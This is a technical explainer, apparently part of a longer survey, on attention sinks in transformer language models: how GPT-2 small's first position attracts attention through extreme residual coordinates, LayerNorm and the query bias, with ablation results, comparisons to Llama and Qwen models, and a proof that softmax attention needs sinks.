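$$\Delta_j = \sum_{d} r_d\, z_{j,d}, \qquad r_d = b_Q \cdot W_K[d]$$

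Here $W_K[d]$ is the row of the key matrix for coordinate $d$, and $r_d$ is a fixed number for each head and coordinate. If coordinate 447 enters the head at about 27.7 times its gain, and if $r_{447}$ times the gain is about 1, this coordinate alone supplies a lead of about 28. The key weight on this coordinate can be of ordinary size, because the coordinate's value after LayerNorm is larger at the first position than it can be at any other.

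Ran-Milo and colleagues checked three things about these quantities, each time pooling all heads in blocks 3 to 10.

They first computed $\Delta_j$ on real texts and subtracted the smallest value within each text and head, which makes the heads comparable without changing the softmax output. The values for the first position formed a separate group, far above those for all other positions, with a long tail of even larger values.

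To test whether the position embedding or the token was responsible, they then compared the direction of the query bias with that of $\mathrm{EPE}_j W_K$, the key that the effective positional encoding produces. The cosine similarity was strongly positive for the first position in most heads and negative for all other positions. The bias therefore raises the score of the first position, and its interaction with the positional signal lowers the scores of the others.

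In the last check, on single coordinates, the absolute value of $r_d$ was systematically larger at 138, 378 and 447 than elsewhere. The absolute value doesn't show whether a coordinate raises or lowers attention, since the extreme values in the stream may be positive or negative, but the positive cosine in the second check shows that the signs match overall. The calculation of $r_d$ also omits the LayerNorm gains, which multiply each coordinate before it reaches the key matrix.

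Training appears to have produced the match between the query bias, the key matrix and the EPE by adjusting all three together. If a higher $\Delta_0$ reduces the model's prediction error, the sum above implies that the benefit of increasing $r_d$ is proportional to $z_{0,d}$, and vice versa. Each would grow fastest where the other is already large, so a small initial match would reinforce itself. This is only a plausible explanation, because Ran-Milo and colleagues did not follow the weights through training. It also cannot explain why the match falls on three single coordinates, because the same reinforcement would work along a direction spread over many.

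### Dial's scaling test

Dial tested the link between coordinate 447 and attention directly by raising and lowering the coordinate by 0.1 at the first position, just after normalization, and recording the change in the attention of every later position in every head. Changing the coordinate before normalization would have been harder to interpret, because it would have shifted the vector's mean and so all 767 other coordinates.

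In blocks 4 to 11, 99.9% of all combinations of head and position gave the first position more attention when the coordinate went up. Lowering it had the opposite effect. Calculus shows what this measures. The attention weight $A_{i0}$ changes with the coordinate at a rate of

$$\frac{\partial A_{i0}}{\partial z_{0,447}} = A_{i0}(1 - A_{i0})\,\frac{q_i \cdot W_K[447]}{8}$$

The factor $A_{i0}(1 - A_{i0})$ is always positive, so attention rises exactly when the query at $i$ has a positive dot product with row 447 of the key matrix. The test therefore shows the sign of that dot product almost everywhere, but gives little information about how much of the sink depends on it. With the round numbers used above, an increase of 0.1 would raise an attention weight of 0.563 by only about 0.003.

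Dial confirmed the sign by plotting the queries. From block 4 onwards, nearly all of them pointed to the positive side of row 447, both on the advertising line and on a longer text about a traveller named Joe. The keys of later positions mostly pointed to the negative side. In the middle blocks these keys were also much longer than the key of the first position, so the first position receives more attention because of its key's direction, not its length.

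Dial's explanation for the agreement among queries differs from the one that Ran-Milo and colleagues give. The vectors at ordinary positions resemble each other, with cosine similarities above 0.5 in many cases, and similar vectors produce similar queries. Both explanations can be true at once. Split the normalized vector at position $i$ into an average over ordinary positions, $\bar z$, and a deviation $\delta_i$. The query becomes

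$$q_i = \delta_i W_Q + (\bar z W_Q + b_Q)$$

The term in brackets is the same at every position, so the average vector acts as a second query bias. The queries alone are not enough to distinguish the two, but setting $b_Q$ to zero separates them.

### Changing one part at a time

This was one of a series of changes that Ran-Milo and colleagues made to the running model. They drew 100 texts each from SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), GSM8K (school-level mathematics problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). They kept only texts of at least 40 tokens and cut each to exactly 40. For each condition, they repeated the measurement that gave 0.563 in the unmodified model, using only the second half of each text and blocks 3 to 10. They left out the first half because early positions attend to the first position simply for lack of alternatives, and blocks 0, 1, 2 and 11 because sinks are weaker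 there. The 0.563 figure therefore describes the blocks where sinks are strong.

| Condition | Attention to the first position | Share of the unmodified value |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.563 | 100% |
| Query bias set to zero in every block | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| $p_0$ replaced by $p_1$ at the first position | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| EPE directions of the first two positions swapped | 0.035 | 6.2% |
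| Raw embedding directions of the first two positions swapped | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Embedding of the first token set to zero | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| All MLPs skipped | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| All position embeddings removed | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Key weights for coordinates 138, 378 and 447 set to zero | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Key weights for three random coordinates set to zero | 0.563 | 100% |

Swapping the EPE directions reduces the first position's share of attention to about 0.034, almost exactly an even share, and replacing $p_0$ with $p_1$ reduces it to half that. This is very strong evidence that the positional signal causes the sink.

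The two swaps need a closer look, because one of them seems to contradict the replacement of $p_0$. Exchanging the raw embedding directions changes nothing, while putting $p_1$ in place of $p_0$ almost abolishes the sink. The difference lies in where the changes take place. The replacement happens at the input, before block 0. Both swaps happen later, in the output of block 0's MLP. Write $m_0$ and $m_1$ for that output at the first two positions, and $\hat u_0$ and $\hat u_1$ for the directions to exchange, scaled to length 1. The swap measures how much of $m_0$ lies along $\hat u_0$, calls that amount $\alpha$, and moves it:

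$$m_0 \leftarrow m_0 - \alpha \hat u_0 + \alpha \hat u_1, \qquad m_1 \leftarrow m_1 + \alpha \hat u_0 - \alpha \hat u_1, \qquad \alpha = m_0 \cdot \hat u_0$$

When $\hat u$ is the EPE direction, the swap moves the extreme coordinates from the first position to the second, and the sink moves with them. Swapping the first position with some position other than the second gives similar results. When $\hat u$ is the direction of the raw embedding, the sink stays at the first position. The raw embedding therefore matters as an input to the MLP, but its direction matters little in the MLP's output. The second swap would be a weak control if the MLP's output had hardly any component along $p_0$, since a small $\alpha$ means a small change. The paper does not report $\alpha$.

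Skipping every MLP halves the attention to the first position. This is consistent with the idea that the MLPs turn the embedding into a strong signal, but it cannot show which MLP does so, and skipping them all removes so much of the model that the attention could have changed for other reasons. Removing all position embeddings is similarly drastic. The first position then receives three times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, perhaps because it is still the only position that attends only to itself.

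### The sink that remains

Much of the sink remains after either of the two changes aimed at the later steps of the proposed circuit. Without the query bias, the first position still receives 0.251 of the attention on average, more than seven times an even share. Without the key weights for the three coordinates, it receives 0.367. These averages can be roughly converted into scores using the 30-position example. The first position's lead in score falls from 29 to about 18 without the query bias, and to about 23 without those key weights. By this estimate, the query bias supplies somewhat more than a third of the lead and the three coordinates about a fifth.

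These figures fit poorly with the claim that the three coordinates are the mechanism through which the positional signal draws attention. The random control shows that they matter far more than other coordinates, but most of the sink remains when the keys cannot use them. Li found something similar after clamping the same coordinates in the residual stream. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the sink remains and leave its causes to future work.

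Dial's measurements suggest two possible explanations for a sink without the query bias. One is that the average vector $\bar z$ can play the same role as the bias, because $\bar z W_Q$ is also the same for all attending positions and remains when $b_Q$ is zero. Ran-Milo and colleagues mention that models built without a query bias might use this substitution, and GPT-2 small could use it alongside its bias.

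The other candidate is that the heads score the remaining positions low. LayerNorm shrinks everything at the first position except the extremes by a factor of about 100. If the extremes then contribute nothing to the key, the key of the first position contains little beyond constants that all the keys share, and its score is close to zero once the contribution of those constants is subtracted. The keys of later positions point away from most queries, so their scores tend to be negative. The first position, with its score near zero, then receives more attention than the 29 later positions. On this reading, the extreme coordinates help the first position in two ways, by raising its score through rows 138, 378 and 447 of the key matrix and by shrinking the rest of its vector. Only the first of these depends on the key weights that Ran-Milo and colleagues set to zero.

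Setting the query bias and the three rows to zero together would show whether the two changes remove the same part of the sink or different parts. The separate results do not show this, because the softmax is not linear and the percentages cannot be added. The averages over 96 heads also do not show whether every head loses part of its sink or some heads lose all of it while others keep theirs.

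## What happens when the extreme values are removed

Several groups have deleted the extreme values to test whether the attention sink and the model's predictions depend on them, and their results seem to conflict. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, the predictions collapse while the sink stays as strong as before. In another, deleting one coordinate at a time barely changes the predictions. Much of the disagreement comes from how and where each group deleted the values.

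### Clamping three coordinates in GPT-2 small

Li clamped coordinates 447, 378 and 138, overwriting them at every boundary in the residual stream so that no block could pass an extreme value on to the attention heads of the next. Li used two replacement values, zero and the coordinate's median in that layer, but reports one set of figures without saying which value produced them. Li also clamped the three massive coordinates in each of two other models.

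| Model | Attention to the first position, before | After | Loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 45, and a loss of 8.3 to about 1 in 4,000. If GPT-2 small gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability, its loss would be 10.8, so the clamped model is only somewhat better than guessing. The clamped Llama-3-8B is worse than guessing, which would give a loss of 11.8 on its larger vocabulary. Clamping three random coordinates never raised the loss by more than 0.18. Li used only eight passages, but the effects are far too large to be sampling noise.

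In Llama-3-8B, the clamp removed the sink and little else from the attention pattern. Attention from each position to itself hardly changed (0.047 before, 0.044 after), and neither did attention to the token just before it (0.046 before, 0.040 after). The freed attention spread over the rest of the text. The entropy of the attention weights rose from 1.37 to 3.84, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 4 positions to one over about 47.

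Li concludes that a model's architecture determines how it produces the sink. On Li's account, the sink in models like Llama-3-8B depends on a few coordinates that an experimenter can remove, while models with LayerNorm produce it in some other way. Llama-3-8B uses RMSNorm, a simpler relative of LayerNorm that divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the mean. It also encodes positions by rotating queries and keys, whereas GPT-2 adds a position vector to the residual stream. Pythia helps a little to separate these possible causes, because it uses LayerNorm but applies the rotation to part of each query and key. Still, comparing three models that also differ in size and training data is not enough to show which design choice matters.

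Clamping GPT-2 small's three coordinates added 4.5 to the loss, so its predictions are very sensitive to changes in them. The loss figures therefore do not support Li's advice that people who compress models should take special care of the massive coordinates in Llama-type models. Li's reason is that LayerNorm models have no comparably fragile channel, which is true for the attention sink but not for predictions.

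### Why the clamp may leave the sink alone

Clamping the three coordinates did not reduce attention to the first position at all. This is odd because attention to that position fell from 0.563 to 0.367 when Ran-Milo and colleagues set the key weights for the same coordinates to zero, which changes much less of the model than a clamp does.

A likely explanation is LayerNorm's divisor, which a few massive activations almost entirely determine, as Sun and colleagues also point out. A clamp acts on the residual stream before LayerNorm, so it changes the divisor for the whole vector. Setting key weights to zero acts after the division, so it leaves that divisor unchanged.

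The size of the difference can be worked out from the round numbers used earlier, with coordinate 447 at 3,000 and the other coordinates at a standard deviation of 3. Let $u$ be the first position's vector without coordinate 447. Leaving out the LayerNorm gains and the small effect of the mean, the key at the first position is

$$k_0 \approx \begin{cases} 27.7\, W_K[447] + \tfrac{1}{108}\, u W_K + b_K & \text{unmodified} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{108}\, u W_K + b_K & \text{key weights set to zero} \\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{3}\, u W_K + b_K & \text{coordinate clamped to zero} \end{cases}$$

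Both interventions remove the first term. The clamp also makes the rest of the vector about 36 times larger in the heads' input, so it is as large there as the vector of any other position.

That remainder could well be enough to mark the first position. It contains the rest of the positional signal, which no other position has, and in Li's experiment it was the same in every passage because every passage began with the same marker token. The query bias and the part of the query shared by all ordinary positions could then favour this fixed vector much as they favour the extremes.

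This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither experiment tests it. The experiments also differ in other ways. Li's clamp changed the queries as well as the keys, and Li used passages of 128 tokens, while Ran-Milo and colleagues used 40. A cleaner test would clamp the three coordinates but hold each LayerNorm's divisor at its value in the unmodified model. If the sink then shrank, the rescaling would account for the difference. The same test would be just as useful on Llama-3-8B, where the sink disappeared even though RMSNorm also rescales the rest of the vector.

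### Hiding one coordinate at a time

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity also dominate the model's behaviour. They set one coordinate to zero in one of the last four layers, ran the model on Wikipedia text, and compared its predictions with the original ones. They repeated this for each coordinate. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

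$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

where $P$ is the original distribution over next tokens $t$ and $Q$ is the distribution after the change. It is zero when the two are identical. They averaged it over 10,000 predictions per coordinate.

"All Bark and No Bite" reports that deleting the dominant coordinates in GPT-2 led to "vanishingly small" changes. Across the paper's four models, deleting a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than deleting an ordinary one, but its influence was far smaller than its share of cosine similarity would suggest. The three coordinates that dominate GPT-2's last layer have so little of the total influence on predictions that their share is almost invisible in the published plot.

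According to a footnote, they zeroed the coordinate by setting its LayerNorm gain and bias to zero. In GPT-2 this removes the coordinate from the input to the component after that LayerNorm but leaves the residual stream unchanged. The divisor also stays the same, so the rest of the vector keeps its normal scale. Li's clamp, by contrast, removed the values from the stream for every later component and rescaled what was left.

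### Deleting more coordinates in more layers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, studied the same kind of fragility, mostly in BERT but also in GPT-2 large, which has 36 blocks and about 770 million parameters. They set to zero the MLP output weights and biases that write into one chosen coordinate in every block. This changed 0.024% of the model's weights and raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2. Doing the same to six coordinates together multiplied the perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, by more than 300. That adds at least 5.7 to the loss, an increase of the same order as the one Li found in GPT-2 small.

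Removing several extreme coordinates together does far more damage than removing one. We would expect this if several coordinates do the same job, because the others can still do it when one is missing. At the first position of GPT-2 small, for example, coordinate 378 or 138 would still be extreme if coordinate 447 were removed. Timkey and van Schijndel tested coordinates one at a time, which would miss this kind of dependence.

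The effect also depends on how many layers are changed. In BERT-base, Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two outlier coordinates in different sets of layers. Disabling them in only the first layer or only the last made little difference. The loss grew steadily as they included more layers, reaching 4.53 with all twelve, compared with 2.30 for the intact model. BERT places its LayerNorms differently from GPT-2, so these numbers do not apply to GPT-2, but the pattern fits the small effects that Timkey and van Schijndel found by changing one late layer at a time.

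### Zero or the usual value

The experiment by Sun and colleagues is the most precise of the group because it changes individual activations and leaves the rest of each dimension alone. They ran it on LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, not on GPT-2. They overwrote only the massive activations, at most four numbers, in the hidden state where these first appear (after the second block in the 7B model), then let the model continue as normal.

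Setting the four numbers to zero raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.47 to infinity and lowered its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of activations of ordinary size did no harm. Setting the four to their average values over 100 other texts left the perplexity at 5.47. In the 13B model, perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with the averages.

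These two results show that the model needs the activations but does not use their variation from text to text. That variation is small. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. The results also show that zero ablation can be misleading by itself. A zero at this coordinate and position never occurred in training, so the collapse shows that later layers rely on a constant, but not what information that constant might carry.

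Li's second replacement value, the median, probably has a quite different effect from the average that Sun and colleagues used. They averaged the massive activations themselves, so their replacement value was near 2,557. If Li took the median over all the positions in a layer, it is the value at an ordinary position, and using it removes the extreme almost as thoroughly as zero does. In GPT-2 small, the equivalent of Sun and colleagues' harmless replacement would be to set coordinate 447 at the first position to about 3,000. That would very probably be harmless too, because the first position's hidden state varies so little.

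| Model | What changes | Positions | Depth | Before or after normalization | Effect on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3 coordinates, to zero or median | all | every boundary | before | loss 3.8 to 8.3 |
| GPT-2 small | 1 coordinate, to zero | all | one of the last 4 layers | after | very small |
| GPT-2 large | MLP writing into 1 coordinate, to zero | all | every block | before | loss 3.0 to 3.2 |
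| GPT-2 large | MLP writing into 6 coordinates, to zero | all | every block | before | perplexity over 300 times higher |
| LLaMA2-7B | up to 4 activations, to zero | those with massive activations | one hidden state | before | perplexity 5.47 to infinity |
| LLaMA2-7B | the same activations, to their average | those with massive activations | one hidden state | before | none |

### What the rise in loss does not tell us

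GPT-2 small depends on something in the three coordinates, but Li's experiment does not show what. Clamping a coordinate at all positions removes both the extreme value at the first position and the moderate values at the other positions, which in coordinate 138 carry information about token frequency.

Rescaling could also do damage at ordinary positions. Timkey and van Schijndel's figures for hidden state 11 allow a rough estimate. Two random tokens there have an average cosine similarity of 0.640, and three coordinates contribute 81% of it, or about 0.52. Those three coordinates must therefore hold, on average, at least 52% of a vector's squared length. If a clamp deletes them, LayerNorm divides the remaining coordinates by a smaller number, which makes them at least $1/\sqrt{0.48} \approx 1.4$ times as large as they would be without the clamp. This is much smaller than the 36-fold change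 at the first position, but it affects every token.

The clamp may also do damage through the first position. The sink survives the clamp, so later positions still direct more than half of their attention to it. They receive its value vector $v_0$, which LayerNorm normally keeps short. After the clamp, the same heads add a much larger vector, unlike the usual one, to every later position. This would explain how the loss can rise so far without any change in the sink. Separating these causes would require one clamp at the first position alone and another at every position except the first.

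A model that suffers a severe loss of this kind may still be able to learn to work without those coordinates. Kovaleva and colleagues tested this on BERT-base with MNLI, a task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Disabling BERT's two outlier coordinates after training it on the task cut accuracy by 27.9 points from 84.1%. Disabling them before that training cut accuracy by only 1.4 points. The dependence is therefore specific to one set of trained weights, and a short period of extra training can produce weights that do the task nearly as well without those coordinates.

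### Training a sink without large numbers

An informal retraining experiment with GPT-2 small's architecture suggests that a model can learn from the start to form an attention sink without extreme values. Each block of the modified model has an extra learned vector of 768 numbers. After the block's MLP runs, this vector replaces the residual stream at the first position. The MLP weights therefore don't have to produce a special state there while also handling ordinary words at every other position.

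Every training passage had 1,024 tokens and began with a marker token, so the replacement removed no information about the text. The model's loss fell below 3 within 14 billion tokens of training. The values in its residual stream at the first position stayed between −3 and 3, about a thousandth of the usual extreme, but later positions still gave the first position a substantial share of their attention.

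The comparison with an ordinary GPT-2 is weaker than it should be because the unmodified runs became unstable at around 8 billion tokens, possibly due to an implementation error. Their extreme values grew uncontrollably, and attention to the first position declined. A fairer comparison continued training from the published weights with and without the additional vectors, and the two losses developed similarly. The experiment therefore shows that a sink can exist without large numbers in the stream, but not that a model trained this way is better.

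Such small values can work because only relative size matters after LayerNorm, and a few coordinates still dominate the learned vectors. Suppose one coordinate is 3 and the others have a standard deviation of 0.1. By the formula in the previous section, LayerNorm scales the large coordinate to about 20, not far below the maximum of 27.7, so the heads receive nearly the same input as they would if it were 3,000. The sink in this model could still depend on outliers that are large relative to the other coordinates, even though their absolute values are small.

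*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* goes further by testing a model without vector-wide normalization, so any sinks in that model cannot depend on it. The study trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one design choice at a time. Its sink ratio measures how common sinks are among a model's heads.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
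|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each layer | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Additional RMSNorm on each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A fixed curve applied to each coordinate (DynamicTanh) | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

The additional RMSNorm limits how much a layer can add to the stream in one step. It cut the largest activation by a factor of seven but hardly changed the sink ratio. The model in the last row uses DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. One extreme value therefore cannot make the whole vector nearly constant, yet this model had the highest sink ratio of the four. It still used the first token as its sink, and the study does not identify how. None of the changes made the perplexity noticeably worse.

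Changes to the training procedure also moved the largest activation and the sink ratio independently. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the largest activation grew to 12,275 and the sink ratio fell to 33.8%. Training for 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion halved the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3%. The largest value in the published GPT-2 small also shrank when its training continued. Past a certain point, the size of the extreme values seems to depend more on the details of training than on what the sink requires.

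### How newer models produce their extremes

In GPT-2 small, one early MLP writes a huge number into the residual stream, and recent models do something similar. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traced massive activations through seven Llama and Qwen models. In each, one or two early MLPs add the extreme values, and one or a few late layers cancel them by adding values of about the same size and the opposite sign. The layers in between contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates. In every model, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the first position.

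The MLPs of these models have a feature that GPT-2's lack. Each neuron multiplies two different weighted sums of the input, one of which first passes through a curve called SiLU. For a large positive input SiLU changes almost nothing, so the neuron's output is close to a product of two linear functions. Such a product grows with the square of the input. The study found that for the coordinates with massive activations, the MLP's output is approximately

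$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot h)^2$$

where $h$ is the normalized input, $s$ is a direction that all of these coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number for those coordinates and a small one for the rest. A vector that lines up with $s$ makes all of them extreme at once, in fixed proportions. The squaring is helpful but not essential. A model with the older type of MLP that GPT-2 uses reached 3,369, and even a model with no MLPs at all reached 637 by building up the values over several layers.

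Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute part of this account in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*. They found that SiLU leaves its input roughly unchanged in only one of the six models they examined. They trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the MLP's input instead of a direction spread over many coordinates. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, it is coordinate 894 of 2,048. In one example, the first token's value at that coordinate was 8.8 after normalization, and its values at all other coordinates were below 2. The other four tokens had values between about −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894.

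They then tested the coordinate with meaningless inputs. They filled the vector with random numbers, some much larger than the rest, and swapped the largest into coordinate 894. The MLP's output then had massive activations, but swapping the largest number into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not produce them. Larger numbers in coordinate 894 gave larger outputs, from about 40 to about 400. This happens because a large value in this coordinate makes one of the MLP's 8,192 neurons dominate the output, and the weights that carry that neuron's result into the stream are concentrated on a few coordinates. A few neurons in block 2 of GPT-2 small do the same for coordinate 447.

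The normalization step may be what makes that one input coordinate large in the first place. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the massive activations in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to a single layer, layer 7 by their numbering. The RMSNorm before that layer's MLP has unusually large gains on some coordinates. The first token's vector is concentrated on those coordinates, so normalization amplifies it far more than other tokens' vectors, and the MLP amplifies it again. Shi and colleagues give the MLP the main role and the gains a regulating one. Their account fits well with a single trigger coordinate, since a large gain can easily make one coordinate stand out, although the two papers concentrate on different models.

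Shi and colleagues also masked some of the coordinates with large RMSNorm gains in the input to attention, starting at the layer where the massive activations arise. This weakened the sink but did not remove it. On a version of Qwen3-4B that they had already fine-tuned, masking with no further training raised scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning by between 0.1 and 0.9 points. These gains are small, but performance did not collapse as it did in LLaMA2-7B. Shi and colleagues changed the input to the attention heads but left the massive activations in the residual stream, as Timkey and van Schijndel did when they hid single coordinates in GPT-2.

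## What attending to the first position does for the model

Most explanations of attention sinks start from the constraint that softmax weights sum to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention at every position, even where it has nothing useful to add. In that case, it can attend to a position whose value vector is so short that adding it changes almost nothing. In GPT-2 small, the first position has such a value vector.

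### How a sink turns a head down

Write $s_{ij}$ for the score $q_i \cdot k_j / 8$. The head's output at position $i$ splits into a part from the first position and a part from all the others:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = A_{i0}\,v_0 + (1 - A_{i0})\sum_{j=1}^{i} B_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad B_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The weights $B_{ij}$ are the ones the head would use if the first position did not exist. They do not depend on $s_{i0}$, so a higher score for the first position shrinks the contribution of every other position by the same factor. If $v_0$ is close to zero, this score mainly controls the size of the head's output. A head that gives the first position 97% of its attention then writes about 3% of what it would write without that position.

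In the middle blocks of GPT-2 small, the value vector at the first position, like its key, is indeed much shorter than those at other positions. The measurement comes from a single short text, but the hidden state there barely varies between texts. LayerNorm helps to explain why $v_0$ can be so short. Leaving out coordinates 138 and 378, which add terms of the same kind,

$$v_0 \approx 27.7\, g_{447}\, W_V[447] + b_V$$

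where $W_V[447]$ is the row of the value matrix for coordinate 447. The rest of the vector, including whatever it holds about the first token, enters at about a hundredth of its size. This matters because language models usually train on documents joined end to end and cut into equal lengths, so the first position often holds an ordinary word. A head can ignore that word if its value weights on a few coordinates are small, and its key weights on the same coordinates can still be large enough to attract attention.

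Every value vector in GPT-2 small contains the bias $b_V$. Since a head's attention weights sum to 1, the head adds this bias in full wherever it attends. An inactive head therefore still writes a constant, but it adds no information about the text.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured the effect in a retrained copy of GPT-2 medium. For each head, they compared the length of the vector it would write if it attended only to the first token with the average length of the vectors it would write for other tokens. In the median head, the first token's vector was 19.4 times shorter. If the same ratio held in a GPT-2 small head that gives the first position 0.97 of its attention, the first position would contribute about 5% of a typical vector's length (0.97/19.4), and the other positions together at most about 3%.

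### Heads that switch on and off

If heads attend to the first position when they find nothing to respond to, they should attend to it less when the text contains something they do respond to. Li tested this in GPT-2 small on induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Joe" came after "named" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "named" attends to "Joe" and makes the model more likely to predict it. On ordinary text, three of these heads, 5.1, 7.2 and 8.1 (block and head, both counted from 0), gave the first position between 0.79 and 0.97 of their attention.

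Li then used inputs made of a marker token followed by a random sequence of tokens and an exact repeat of that sequence. During the first copy, with nothing to match, the induction heads kept attending to the marker. During the second copy, their attention moved to the matching place in the first copy and reached 0.84 to 0.93 there. Heads that always attend to the previous token, such as 4.11, barely changed between the two kinds of input. Because the tokens were random, the induction heads were responding to the repetition, not to meaning.

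A sink also lets a head ignore weak matches and respond sharply to strong ones, because it raises the score a match needs to receive much attention. Take a head that gives the first position 0.97 of its attention and divides the rest evenly among 100 others. By the softmax formula, the first position's score is about 8.1 higher than each of the others. Suppose one of the 100 matches the query, and its score rises by 5. Without the first position, it would receive 60% of the attention. With the first position present, it receives about 4%, and the head stays almost inactive. To receive 90%, its score must rise by more than 10.

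Heads in larger models behave the same way. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. In their example, the apostrophe had the longest value vector and the marker had the shortest, so the head writes strongly after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise.

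Some heads switch on or off depending on the kind of text rather than a single token. Tianyu Guo and colleagues found one in Llama 2-7B in 2024, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) reproduces the example. The head spreads its attention in varied patterns on computer code but attends almost entirely to the first position on Wikipedia text. Guo and colleagues call such a head active–dormant.

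#### Neurons that control the switch

A head can also become inactive because the score of the first position rises. Gurnee and colleagues looked for MLP neurons that cause this. A neuron writes along a fixed direction in the residual stream, and a head in a later block turns that direction into part of its query. For a neuron with output direction $\hat o_n$, scaled to length 1, they computed

$$h_n = (\hat o_n W_Q)\cdot k_0$$

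A neuron that fires at position $i$ should increase the attention that position $i$ gives to the first position if $h_n$ is positive, and reduce it if $h_n$ is negative. They compared the scores of all neurons and heads in the retrained GPT-2 medium with those of random directions, then tested the most promising pairs in the running model.

For head 0 of block 5, neuron 3594 had the highest score in block 4. Gurnee and colleagues deleted this neuron's contribution from the input to that one head, at the attending position only, and left the rest of the model unchanged. They used only tokens from the second half of each text, because early tokens have few positions to attend to. When the neuron had been active, deleting its contribution reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output vector longer. They call it an attention deactivation neuron because it normally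 reduces the head's output, and they plot five more examples of neurons that increase or reduce a head's output.

The test is more specific than most of the evidence on sinks because it traces a signal from one neuron, through one head's attention, to the length of that head's output. It doesn't show what information the neuron responds to or how many heads have such a neuron. It was also run on a different model, so neuron 3594 has no direct counterpart in GPT-2 small. Still, the two models share an architecture, and the induction heads in GPT-2 small show that its heads can switch in the same way.

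#### How many heads have a strong sink

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2024) counts a head as having a sink if later positions give the first one more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In GPT-2 XL, 77.0% of heads had a sink on natural text of 64 tokens, compared with 70.3% on random tokens and 62.3% on a single token repeated 64 times.

In Mistral-7B and the Llama models tested, by contrast, repeating one token reduced the share of heads with a sink to zero. These models have no position embeddings in the residual stream, so identical tokens at the start of a text have identical vectors. All of these vectors have massive activations, and attention spreads over all of them. GPT-2's position embeddings keep the first position distinct even when every token is the same, which fits the evidence that GPT-2 small's sink depends on the position and not on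 the token.

### Is a sink unavoidable under softmax?

Ran-Milo, who also led the study of GPT-2 small's sink circuit, proves that models with softmax attention must form a sink to do some tasks. The task in the proof is a simplified version of what a head does when it acts only on a trigger.

Each input is a sequence of at least four vectors. The first vector contains only a mark identifying it as the first. One later vector, at a random position, is marked as the trigger, and all the others carry a third mark. Every vector except the first also contains random numbers drawn from a continuous distribution, which stand for the content of the text. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all vectors so far except the first. At every other position, it must output zero. The model's overall error is its largest error at any position of any possible input.

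The theorem for a single attention layer states that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every model with an error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

$$A_{i0} \ge 1 - \varepsilon \quad \text{at every position } i \text{ except the trigger}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. As the model gets better at the task, nearly all attention from ordinary positions has to go to the first one.

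The proof works because a value vector is the same for every position that attends to it. Suppose a model does the task almost perfectly, but some ordinary positions give a noticeable share of their attention to another ordinary vector. The output at those positions must be close to zero, so the value of the vector they attend to must be close to zero too. (The proof also considers shorter sequences, to rule out several large values cancelling each other.) But the head must use those same vectors to compute the average at the trigger. If the value matrix maps them to nearly zero, two sequences with clearly different content produce nearly the same output at the trigger, although the correct outputs differ. This contradicts the assumption that the model is almost perfect. The first vector is the only one the head can attend to without this conflict, because the average never includes it.

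A second, much weaker theorem covers models with several layers. It guarantees only that, in at least one layer, at least one position gives nearly all its attention to the first vector. When Ran-Milo trained a model with four layers of four heads each on the task, one head gave the first vector almost no attention while others formed strong sinks.

A third theorem shows that one layer can do the task perfectly without attending to the first vector if it uses ReLU attention instead of softmax. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero, leaves positive ones unchanged, and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. In Ran-Milo's training runs on 16-token sequences, only the models with softmax formed sinks.

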